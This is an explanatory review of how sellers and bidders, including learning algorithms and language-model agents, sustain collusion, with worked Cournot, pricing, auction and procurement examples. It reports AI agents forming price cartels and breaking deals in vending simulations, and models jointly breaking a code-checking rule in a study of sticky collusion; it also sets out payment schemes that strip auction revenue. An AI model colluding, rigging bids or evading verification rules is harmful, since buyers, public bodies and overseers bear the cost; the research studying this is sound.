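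When costs are private, a proposer no longer knows what its rival would accept. *Communication and side payments in a duopoly with private costs* (Dechenaux and Mago, 2019) studies a laboratory market with repeated price competition, chat and side payments. Each seller's cost changed at random every period, and only that seller knew it. In theory, a low-cost seller will pay a high-cost rival to stay out, then serve the whole market at the monopoly price.

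Such a deal can be efficient and still harm buyers. In the Cournot example, suppose one seller has no costs and everyone knows that its rival has a cost of 30 per unit. Without a contract, the low-cost seller sells 50 units and its rival sells 20, at a price of 50, and they earn 2,500 and 400. If the low-cost seller pays its rival 400 to stay out, it can sell 60 units at a price of 60. The total surplus of sellers and buyers rises from 5,350 to 5,400, because nobody produces the expensive units any more, but the buyers' surplus falls from 2,450 to 1,800.

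If only the rival knows its cost, the deal may fall through. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 0 or 30, and the low-cost seller, which proposes the deal, can offer only a fixed sum for staying out of the market. A rival with no costs would want 1,600. A rival with a cost of 30 would want 625 rather than 400, because if it refused, the proposer would assume it had no costs and sell less. The rival would always accept 1,600, but that would leave the proposer with 2,000. An offer of 625 earns the proposer about 2,288 on average, so it makes the lower offer, and half the time the rival refuses and the two compete. More flexible contracts might make refusals less common.

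### New entrants and partial cartels

A high price attracts new sellers. If a third seller with no costs joins the original market after the other two have signed their contract, its best reply to their 60 units is to sell 30. The price falls to 30 and all three earn 900, as they would without any contract. Buyers pay less than the 40 they paid with two sellers and no contract.

The two signatories could pay the newcomer slightly more than 900 to stay away. They would keep nearly 2,700 between them instead of 1,800, but the payment would give other firms a reason to threaten entry.

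An incumbent might instead sign a contract with its customer to keep an entrant out. Jackson and Wilkie discuss a 1987 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which this happens even though the outcome is inefficient. The customer consents, but the entrant has no chance to make an offer. So even if a buyer can veto a contract that would hurt it, the contract can still harm a firm outside it.

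Suppose next that three sellers are already in the market and only two of them cooperate. Without cooperation, each sells 30 at a price of 30 and earns 900. If the two act as one seller, the market behaves like a duopoly. The pair sell 40 between them, the outsider also sells 40, and the price is 40. Each of the pair earns 800, less than before, while the outsider earns 1,600.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) explained why in *Losses from Merger*. If the outsider kept selling 30, the pair would cut their sales to 45 and raise their joint profit from 1,800 to 2,025. But the outsider responds by selling more, which lowers the pair's profit by more than the cut would have raised it. With linear demand and equal, constant costs per unit, a merger of two firms always lowers their joint profit if any outsiders remain, and so does any merger of fewer than 80% of the firms. Within that range,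 adding firms to the merger can increase the loss. For example, when seven of twelve firms merge, they lose more than any smaller group would.

A contract is more flexible than a merger because it can fix the signatories' output before the outsiders choose theirs. If the outsiders can see the contract, the signatories' most profitable total output in this market is 60, however many sellers remain outside.

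| Who signs | Signatories' output without and with the contract | Price without and with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three sellers | 60 and 60 | 30 and 30 |
| Two of four sellers | 48 and 60 | 24 and 20 |
| Three of four sellers | 72 and 60 | 24 and 30 |

In a market with three sellers, two of them have nothing to gain from signing such a contract with each other. In a market with four, two would use it to sell more so that the others sell less, and buyers would benefit. The price goes up only when three of the four sign.

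Secrecy changes this result. If the outsider in the three-seller market expects no contract and sells 30, the other two gain by secretly agreeing to cut their sales. An outsider that anticipates this sells 40 instead, leaving the pair with 800 each, which is less than they would earn if they could prove they had no contract.

#### Why price competition is different

Partial cartels are a greater threat when sellers offer different products and compete on price. Suppose each of three sellers has no costs and sells 78 units, minus 5 times its own price, plus 2 times the sum of its rivals' prices. If all three compete, each charges 13 and earns 845. If two set their prices jointly, each of them charges 18 and earns 972, while the outsider raises its price to 15 and earns 1,125.

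The results differ because the outsider responds differently. In the Cournot market, when its rivals cut their sales, the outsider sells more, which pushes the price back down. Here, when its rivals raise their prices, the outsider raises its own, which sends some customers back to the pair. All three sellers gain and every product becomes more expensive, so only the buyers have a reason to object. Still, the outsider gains most, so each seller would rather let the other two form the cartel.

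Merger economists are still studying how far the older Cournot results apply to more realistic markets. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke, 2025) addresses this question with a model of price competition in which firms can differ in any way and each sell several products. Most online sellers set prices rather than quantities, so the example with differentiated products is probably the better guide to pricing agents.

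### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested the full contracting augmentation in an oligopoly, with learning sellers that can propose and sign binding transfers and a demand curve from which buyers' losses can be measured. Several studies have tested parts of this setup.

The most direct evidence is on profit sharing, though it comes from people rather than software. Bruttel and Schudy (2017) ran a laboratory experiment in which a parent firm redistributed profits among its subsidiaries, which competed in a Cournot market with no outside firms. Nearly every parent firm settled on a single scheme, usually equal or proportional sharing.

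Equal sharing is a simple reward-transfer contract. In the two-seller example, each seller would receive half of the total profit, so both would want total sales of 60 units. Sharing in proportion to output would change nothing, because sellers who charge the same price would get back what they had earned. Consistent with this, subsidiaries in the experiment that shared proportionally earned close to the competitive profit. Overall, only about half of the firms colluded, even though their owner wanted the highest total profit and could set their incentives. Independent sellers would first have to agree on a scheme.

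The closest test with learning algorithms changes their rewards to reduce collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes a method called CURB, which measures how much a seller's behaviour differs depending on whether its rival has cooperated or defected. During training, CURB penalises the seller for this difference, because a seller that reacts strongly may be punishing price cuts. This substantially reduced collusion in both Cournot and Bertrand markets. Learning sellers therefore respond to altered rewards, but the designer imposed these changes without the sellers' agreement.

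CURB would probably not stop a cartel that relies on a contract. Under the contract with a charge of 30, a seller does best by selling 30, whether its rival sold 30 or 45 in the previous round. Because the seller's behaviour doesn't depend on what its rival did, CURB has nothing to penalise.

Sharing revenue between sellers doesn't always harm buyers. *A shared-revenue Bertrand game* (Pabari, Ghai and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, 2025) analyses a firm that can serve customers itself or let an independent seller do so in return for a share of the revenue. For some costs and revenue shares, the independent seller raises both the firm's payoff and consumer surplus. The model is theoretical and describes a partnership between a marketplace and a seller on it, so it gives little reason to think that revenue sharing between two established rivals would be harmless. But it shows that a ban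 on all payments between competitors would also block some deals that help customers.

Experiments with language-model sellers have most of what a direct test would need. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) uses Cournot markets and compares consumer surplus with its level in the competitive equilibrium, but its sellers can't sign contracts. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) has five buyers and five sellers, all language models, and lets the sellers message one another. Because the buyers are also agents, they could in principle hold a veto.

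A partial cartel needs at least three sellers, but studies of language models in markets often have only two, which interact through a fixed procedure, as *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out. *Winning at Any Cost* (2021) trained two reinforcement learners to collude against a third in a simple game. With a communication channel, the pair gained an advantage after about five episodes but had lost it after about 45. They could not pay each other or make binding commitments.

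It is uncertain whether learning sellers would find the contract in the Cournot example. The contract has only two terms, a threshold and a charge, so it is not much more complicated than the contracts that MOCA agents learned to sign. But competing firms have no common designer, so a platform or a software supplier would have to take on that role. Current language models can write such a contract, but they might refuse to because it is price fixing.

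A simple experiment could settle much of this, because the theory gives precise predictions. In the two-seller market, the total quantity should be 80 without contracts, 60 if only the sellers sign, and 120 if the buyers' agent must sign as well.

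## How much do agents raise prices without contracts?

The sellers in the Cournot example interact only once. Sellers who interact repeatedly may already keep prices high through tacit collusion, so a contract may raise them less.

### The market used in most experiments

Most of the experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers set prices at the same moment, period after period, for similar products that cost $1 to make. Some customers stay with the dearer product and some buy nothing. With 100 potential customers, seller 1 sells

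q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

If the sellers met only once, both would charge $1.47 in equilibrium and earn about $22 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 on each. The higher price would cut the buyers' surplus from about $72 to $33.

A seller whose rival charges $1.92 does best in the current period by cutting its own price to $1.66, which earns it about $41, a gain of $7. If the rival responds by charging $1.47 forever, the seller loses $12 in every later period. In that case, the cut doesn't pay if the discount factor γ is at least 7 ÷ (7 + 12), or about 0.4.

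The threat is weaker if the rival might miss the price cut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the threshold when the rival notices a cut with probability ρ. With the numbers above, it is 7 ÷ (7 + 12ρ). If the rival notices a quarter of all cuts, the threshold rises to 0.7, so only more patient sellers can sustain the high price.

### Q-learning and its critics

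The modern debate began in 2020, when the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning algorithms in this market. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action a in each situation s, here the prices in the previous period. After each action, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the profit just earned and α sets how far the estimate moves. Nothing in the rule mentions the rival or collusion, yet the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other answered with a short spell of low prices and then both returned to the high price.

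*A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reviews two objections. John Asker and colleagues showed in 2022 that Q-learning can produce high prices even where no collusive strategy is feasible, so some of the increase may come from how the algorithm learns. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found in 2024 that the algorithms also punish a rival for raising its price, which makes little sense as a way of protecting a cartel.

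Another objection was that few firms were likely to use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs a long and costly training period and a competitor can easily exploit the trained algorithm.

### Language models need no training period

Language models don't need that training, because a firm can describe the task to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a separate copy of GPT-4 control each of the two sellers. Each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The copies couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that their rival was a computer.

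The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated this aim, while the second added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and total profit came close to the monopoly level. A firm could easily choose the first prompt without intending to collude.

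The models may set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the notes influence the price, but it doesn't show that the rival would have started a price war.

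#### How differences between sellers lower the price

Identical sellers may be the easiest case for collusion. Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and varied one factor at a time, running each combination ten times for up to 1,000 periods per run. The prompt set γ to 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for myopic ones.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
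| Two myopic | $1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient models of 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information more than halved the price increase, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size barely mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The Q-learner and the language model never settled on a common price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to coordinate.

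The figures for larger groups understate the price increases because their baseline is always $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers and the other demand settings unchanged, the competitive price would be lower, at about $1.37 for three sellers and $1.31 for five. On that basis, the five sellers' price of $1.51 is about 15% above the competitive level, not 3%. The three sellers' price of $2.00 is what a monopolist with three products would charge.

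Without a contract, two patient sellers charge $1.80 and earn about $33 each. That is nine-tenths of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit, so a contract can add little. When one seller is myopic, the pair get only about halfway.

### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Two sellers might keep prices high because they fear punishment, or because they follow rules of thumb that happen to produce high prices, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* separates these cases by copying a market in mid-run and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. The original and the copy share the same random draws, so any later difference between them comes almost entirely from the cut.

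Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the test forces one down to $1.63. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. Even without collusion, a seller that cares only about today's profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44. The test counts a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and makes the cut unprofitable.

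Q-learners pass this test in the pricing market. They respond to a price cut with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first loses money, so Calvano and colleagues' finding holds up there. In a simulated financial market, however, Q-learners traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, yet never reacted when one of them deviated. They had abandoned aggressive orders because random noise had made a few of those orders look bad, much as the critics had suspected.

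#### What small language models learned

The researchers also trained small language models with reinforcement learning, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters. The result depended on the rival in training.

- Against copies of itself, the model learned to add a fixed markup to its cost and ignore its rival. Prices ended close to the competitive level.
- Against a rival that always copied its last price (a strategy called tit-for-tat), it learned to keep its price high, but not to punish a cut.
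- Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts, which is tit-for-tat.

Models trained against tit-for-tat were then paired with their own copies, as were models trained against the undercutting rival. In the main examples, both kinds of pair charged $2, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a 10% price cut was profitable in the pairs trained against tit-for-tat, because the other model didn't respond, and it lost money in the pair trained against the undercutting rival.

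Even that enforcement was unreliable, emerging in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and only narrowly in two of those. Price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other seller matched them, because $2 is above the monopoly price and a small joint cut raises both sellers' profits. A full price war would have deterred the undercutting rival in training, but no model learned to start one on its own because the models almost never tried it.

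These were very small models, and nine runs leave a wide margin of error. The study's most capable pricing agent, GPT-5.2, had no extra training and matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their results extend to GPT-5.2. The sessions in the enforcement study were shorter and used only one of the two prompts, so the disagreement may be due to the set-up or to chance.

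#### Why prices and written reasoning can mislead

Fish and colleagues found that a seller's price tends to follow its rival's earlier price, a pattern consistent with punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reproduced this pattern with a model instructed to consider only the current period. Punishing a rival has no benefit within a single period, so the pattern is weak evidence of a cartel.

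The models' written reasoning is also a poor guide to how they set prices. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses and never retaliated. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate, but its reasoning didn't match how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive price.

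### When sellers can talk

The five sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* value each lot of metal at $80, and the five buyers value it at $100. Each can trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers ran ten sessions in which the sellers, all GPT-4.1, could message one another and ten in which they couldn't.

With messages, the sellers coordinated more and asked for higher and more similar prices. The average trade price rose from $87.71 to $90.52, although the margins of error overlap. Total profit fell from $613 to $451, probably because buyers refused the higher prices. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade suggests about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

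A threatening message from the chief executive raised the average price to $96.26, but profit was only $378. The chief executive said in the message that management was tracking the average price of completed trades, so the sellers had reason to keep prices high even if they sold less.

The study uses $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. The study shows that messages help sellers coordinate, but its evidence that buyers paid more than they would under competition is much weaker.

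#### Price cartels in a vending simulation

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, is a longer and less tidy test. A model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there in February 2026. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the model wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". It cooperated only on prices, and also directed its competitors to expensive suppliers.

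Later models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The tendency to collude evidently depends on the model and doesn't simply grow with capability.

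An agent may also refuse to collude out of caution rather than principle. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model turning down a joint price rise as "risky and probably against the rules". It might have accepted if the rules had clearly allowed it.

Nothing enforces these agreements, and the models break them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

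### Does collusion outlast its cause?

A pricing agent might keep colluding after its reason to collude has gone. The closest evidence comes from a software-checking study, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), in which two language models checked pieces of code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed a model to accept only if it had seen its partner's complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and the channel between the models carried messages of only 200, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rules. The models were rewarded for judging the work correctly, which usually favoured accepting.

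Once a pair of models had twice accepted each other's work in breach of the rule, Cahyono saved their history and continued it under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models. After a notice that rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still broke the rule together in 56% of episodes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100%. When Cahyono erased both models' memories, no pair broke the rule together.

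Replacing one model was less effective than replacing both. Without rewards, the newcomer never broke the rule, but the remaining model still broke it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. With rewards, the collusion often returned. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced model stayed, compared with 2 of 15 when both were new.

Pricing agents may behave differently. Cahyono tried two market settings but couldn't get a usable test, because new agents didn't start from competitive prices. Earlier Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when they met a new rival, since each had adapted to its training partner. Language models carry their history in text that they can apply to any partner, so their collusion might well last longer. This is an inference from the code-checking task.

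### What a binding contract would replace

In theory, sellers can sustain a high price without a contract if they interact repeatedly, are patient and can credibly threaten to punish price cuts. The experiments support the role of patience most directly, because changing γ in the prompt moved the price from $1.47 to $1.80. Hiding one seller's prices from the other also weakened coordination. The evidence on punishment is mixed, since some pairs held high prices without it. Without punishment, high prices last only as long as neither seller tries a price cut and finds it profitable.

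A binding contract would make all three conditions unnecessary. In the same market, suppose a seller must pay its rival $12 in any period when it charges less than $1.92. Charging $1.92 is then its best choice whatever the rival charges, even if the market lasts one period and γ is 0. The rival doesn't have to start a price war, which would cost it money too. This is a calculation from the demand formula, not an experimental result.

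The same calculation suggests that contracts would matter most between a patient and a myopic seller. Moving to $1.92 would earn them about $6 more each per period on average, compared with only about $1 more each for two patient sellers. The myopic seller would also have a reason to sign, because the extra profit comes immediately.

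## Can payments between bidders defeat an auction or a procurement tender?

Bidders in an auction, like sellers in a market, can pay each other not to compete. Such a deal leaves out the seller who runs the auction or the public body that invites tenders.

Software already places most of the bids in online advertising, an industry estimated at more than 1% of US GDP. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies what happens when the people who use such software also let it pay the other bidders. The paper proves that, in both common types of auction, at least one bidder gains by starting to pay the others, and that the seller can lose most or all of its revenue.

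### Users set the payments, then the agents learn

The model has two stages. First, each user chooses a payment policy, which fixes how much its agent will pay each other agent for every possible combination of actions. The users know one another's payoffs and choose their policies once, at the same time. The agents then play the same game many times and learn from what they earn, including the payments. In each round, agent i's reward is

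uᵢ(s) + Σⱼ [pⱼᵢ(s) − pᵢⱼ(s)],

where s lists everyone's actions, uᵢ(s) is the agent's payoff from the game itself and pⱼᵢ(s) is what agent j pays agent i. The payments sum to zero, as in a reward-transfer contract. But nobody has to consent to a policy, so it is closer to the one-sided promises that Jackson and Wilkie analysed.

The agents are no-regret learners, which means that their average shortfall per round against the best fixed action in hindsight shrinks towards zero. If one action is always worse than another, such an agent eventually almost stops playing it. A user can therefore steer a rival's agent by changing the payoffs of its actions, without knowing which algorithm it runs.

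A game is stable if no user gains by being the first to pay. More exactly, paying nothing must be an equilibrium of the users' choice of policies when the agents play for long enough, whichever no-regret algorithms the agents use. In an unstable game, some user has a reason to start paying, but instability alone doesn't determine how the other users will respond or who will lose.

### A second-price auction with no revenue

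In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is safe because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5. If both bid their values, the first wins at a price of 0.5, for a profit of 0.5. Learning agents tend to produce a lower price even without payments between them, since the losing bidder has no reason to bid as high as 0.5.

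The user with the higher value can bring the price down to zero with two promises:

- If its own agent bids exactly 1, it pays the rival 0.01 for bidding zero and nothing for any other bid.
- If its own agent bids anything else, it pays the rival a very large sum, M.

The second promise makes bidding 1 the best action for the user's own agent, whatever the rival does. The agent learns to bid 1, so it stops having to pay M. The rival could win only by outbidding that agent and paying 1 for an item worth 0.5, so it does best to bid zero and collect the 0.01. The top bidder then gets the item for nothing and keeps 0.99.

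The plan could fail without M. Once the rival bids zero, every positive bid wins the item for free, so the top bidder's agent would have no reason to keep bidding 1. If its bid drifted down to 0.2, the rival could profitably outbid it. M also makes the agent too expensive to bribe, because the rival would have to offset M to get it to bid less. With two bidders, the proof uses an M of more than four times the item's value. Committing to the bid through code could serve the same purpose.

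Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this arrangement is an approximate equilibrium, in which no user can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its policy. The result holds for any number of bidders if the two highest values differ. The seller earns revenue only in the early rounds, while the agents are still learning. But they prove only that such an equilibrium exists, so there may be others in which the seller earns more.

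### A first-price auction with low bids

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the bidder with the higher value can't deter its rival with a high bid without paying it. The result for this auction covers a narrower but common class of "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action that has clearly earned less than another so far. With values of 1 and 0.5 and no payments between the bidders, these learners can settle only on a price of 0.5, which leaves the higher-value bidder a profit of 0.5 and its rival nothing.

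Suppose the top bidder pays its rival 0.25 whenever the rival bids zero. The rival won't bid zero every time, because the top bidder's agent would then learn to bid close to zero, and the rival could win an item worth 0.5 to it for almost nothing. Both agents therefore keep varying their bids. The rival never bids more than 0.25, because winning at a higher price would leave it with less than the 0.25 it gets for bidding zero. The top bidder then has no reason to bid more than 0.25 either.

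The probability that a bid is x or less, for x between 0 and 0.25, is

0.25 ÷ (0.5 − x) for the top bidder and 0.75 ÷ (1 − x) for the rival.

So the top bidder bids zero half of the time and the rival three-quarters of the time.

| | No payments | Payment of 0.25 for a zero bid |
|---|---|---|
| Top bidder's average payoff | 0.50 | 0.5625 |
| Rival's average payoff | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller's average revenue | 0.50 | about 0.10 |
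| Total | 1 | about 0.91 |

The seller's revenue in the last column is calculated from the two bid distributions. The total falls because the rival, who values the item less, wins about 18% of the auctions. These values are close to the worst case, since the loss is at most about 9% of the total for any pair of values.

A payment of 0.25 is the most profitable one of this kind for the top bidder. With values v₁ and v₂ and a payment of η, the top bidder earns

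v₁ − v₂ + η(v₂ − η) ÷ v₁,

which is largest when η is half of v₂. A larger payment would lower the bids further but cost more than it saved.

Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions with these numbers, using a standard no-regret algorithm called Hedge, which shifts weight towards actions that have earned more. The bids closely matched the predicted distributions. When the researchers varied the two values, the rival's share of wins also closely matched the predictions. Other algorithms gave similar results. The researchers set the payment themselves, so the simulation tests how agents respond to it but not whether users would think of it.

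The users might settle on other policies, perhaps with payments in both directions. But the top bidder can always return whatever it receives and use the policy above, so it gets at least 0.5625 in every equilibrium. The seller therefore always gets less than 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375, and both bidders are better off than without payments. In this respect the result is stronger than the one for second-price auctions, which covers only one equilibrium.

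#### A third bidder

A third bidder limits the seller's loss in a first-price auction. Suppose the third bidder values the item at 0.4. Paying the second bidder to bid zero would then be pointless, because the third would still bid up to 0.4. The top bidder can instead pay the second to bid only 0.4, and the best payment is 0.05, half the difference between the second and third bidders' values. The bids then lie between 0.4 and 0.45, and the top bidder gains only about 0.004. The auction is still unstable, but the seller loses little. The top bidder might do better by paying both rivals, a case that the theorem on revenue doesn't cover.

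#### Why learners need the payments

The economists Michal Feldman, Brendan Lucier and Noam Nisan showed in 2016 that some low-revenue patterns of bidding in a first-price auction leave no bidder with any regret. According to Kolumbus and colleagues, however, nobody had described a natural process by which learning agents would reach such a pattern. Users can't reach one by misreporting their values to their own agents, for instance, but they can by making a payment. If two bidders both value the item at 1 and one pays the other about 0.37 for each zero bid, their bids follow the no-regret pattern with the lowest revenue.

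### When does paying pay?

Kolumbus and colleagues also derive a condition for other games. Suppose the agents have settled on some way of playing, and one user considers paying the others to switch to a particular outcome. Each of the other players must end up with at least as much as it could get by responding selfishly to the new outcome. The user gains if the switch raises the total payoff by more than the combined amount the other players must gain.

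In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual informing to mutual silence raises the prisoners' combined payoff by 2. But a prisoner whose partner stays silent could go free by informing, so it will stay silent only if it gets at least 0, which is 2 more than it gets when both inform. This uses up the whole gain and leaves nothing for the prisoner who pays.

Paying is much more attractive when the better outcome is already an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. If both agents are stuck defecting, one user can promise to pay the other a large sum whenever the first user's own agent defects. That agent learns to cooperate, the other agent learns to do the same, and after that no payment is due. A game with finitely many actions is not stable if no-regret agents could settle on play with a lower total payoff than the game's best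 equilibrium in fixed actions.

In a two-player game, payments never leave either player worse off in equilibrium. A user who would lose from the other's payments can return them all and make none of its own, which restores the original game. In the Cournot example, a seller could promise to pay its rival a very large sum if its own agent sold anything other than 60 units. The agent would then sell 60 and earn 1,800 instead of 1,600, while the rival would sell 30 and earn 900. This makes the market unstable, but the policy wouldn't last, because the rival would do better to promise the money back.

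This protection fails with three or more players, because a player can return the money it receives but can't cancel a payment between two others. The auctioneer has even less protection because it isn't a player in the model. It can lose all its revenue while both bidders gain.

### From selling an item to buying a service

The theorems cover auctions that sell something. In procurement, the buyer runs the auction and the lowest bid wins. The following example adapts the results to that setting, but Kolumbus and colleagues did not prove or test this adaptation.

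Suppose a city will pay at most 100 for a job that would cost one firm 60 and another 80. A firm's discount below 100 corresponds to a bid in an auction. The largest discounts the firms could offer without losing money are 40 and 20, which correspond to the bidders' values.

In a second-price tender, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose two firms bid for a city contract, and the work would cost one firm 60 and the other 80. If both bid their costs, the city pays 80 and the cheaper firm makes a profit of 20. If the cheaper firm instead commits to bidding 60 and pays its rival 1 to bid 100, the city pays 100 and the cheaper firm's profit rises to 39.

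The numbers from the earlier example, multiplied by 40, apply to a first-price tender because 40 and 20 are in the same ratio as 1 and 0.5. The cheaper firm pays its rival 10 each time the rival bids 100. Every bid then lies between 90 and 100, and the city pays about 96 on average instead of 80. The firms' average profits rise from 20 and 0 to 22.5 and 10. The more expensive firm wins about 18% of the tenders, which raises the average cost of doing the work by 3.6.

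The price ceiling limits the damage in both cases. With a ceiling of 85, the second-price tender would cost the city at most 85. Similarly, in auction theory, a seller should set a higher minimum price when more bidders are colluding.

But to choose a good ceiling, a buyer needs to know roughly what the work costs, and past prices are a poor guide if bidders have been colluding. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) studies a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino that rigged almost every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to or above the official engineers' estimates. After it collapsed, they were about 30 percentage points below the estimates. The engineers had evidently come to treat the cartel's prices as normal. Imhof and his co-authors estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%, compared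 with 15% to 30% in most earlier studies of bid rigging. The 183 cartel tenders in their data were worth 248 million Swiss francs, so an overcharge of 45% would have cost the buyers about 77 million.

### Learning bidders without payments

Learning bidders seldom keep prices high in a tender when they have no way to pay one another. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) models repeated tenders in which each firm offers either a fair price or a higher, collusive one. If only one firm offers the fair price, it gets the whole contract, and firms that choose the same price share it. The agents can see how often each firm has chosen each price, since public authorities often publish such data.

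Two equal firms bidding for a contract can face another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the contract is worth 100 at the fair price and 150 at the collusive price, and the firms split it if they offer the same price. If both offer the collusive price, each gets 75. If both offer the fair price, each gets 50. If only one offers the fair price, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing.

The researchers tested groups of two and five firms. Firms had equal market power in some groups and unequal power in others. All the firms in a group used the same learning algorithm. The table shows how often they all offered the collusive price.

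| Algorithm | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 3% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 1% |
| Multi-agent PPO | 10% to 11% | 1% |
| Deep Q-learning | 16% to 17% | 2% |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 55% to 58% | 43% if equal, 8% if unequal |

Firms that chose at random would all offer the collusive price 25% of the time in groups of two and 3% of the time in groups of five. Four of the five algorithms did so less often. More sophisticated algorithms weren't consistently more collusive, since UCB is one of the simplest.

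Unlike the others, UCB never explores at random, but always picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Identical copies therefore tend to choose the same price at the same time. They mostly compare what they earn when everyone is fair with what they earn when everyone colludes, and seldom learn how profitable it is to undercut the others. Competing firms would probably break this symmetry if they used different software or data, but might not if they bought the same software from one supplier.

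Sadoune and colleagues conclude that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder generally resists collusion unless someone engineers it. But the table counts only tenders in which every firm offered the collusive price. The researchers note that firms that chose different prices may in effect have been taking turns to win. Their agents could not pay one another, nor could they exchange messages as the language models did in the double auctions.

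Firms can use a contract as one way to collude. If the two firms in the example agreed that a firm offering the fair price must pay the other 51, each firm would do better to offer the collusive price whatever its rival did. Silence is the better choice under the prisoners' contract for the same reason. A no-regret learner would therefore end up offering the collusive price. This is a calculation from the model's payoffs, not an experimental result.

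### Bidders who don't know each other's values

In the payment-policy game, every user knows what the item is worth to the others. Without that knowledge, they wouldn't know which of them should win. In the second-price example, both users might believe they have the higher value and make the top bidder's two promises. Each agent would then have to bid its own value to avoid paying M, and the price would be 0.5, as it is under competition.

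The right payment in a first-price auction also depends on the rival's value. If the top bidder offers the rival 0.25 to bid zero and the rival values the item at only 0.2, the rival always bids zero and the top bidder keeps 0.75, less than the 0.8 it would have kept by competing.

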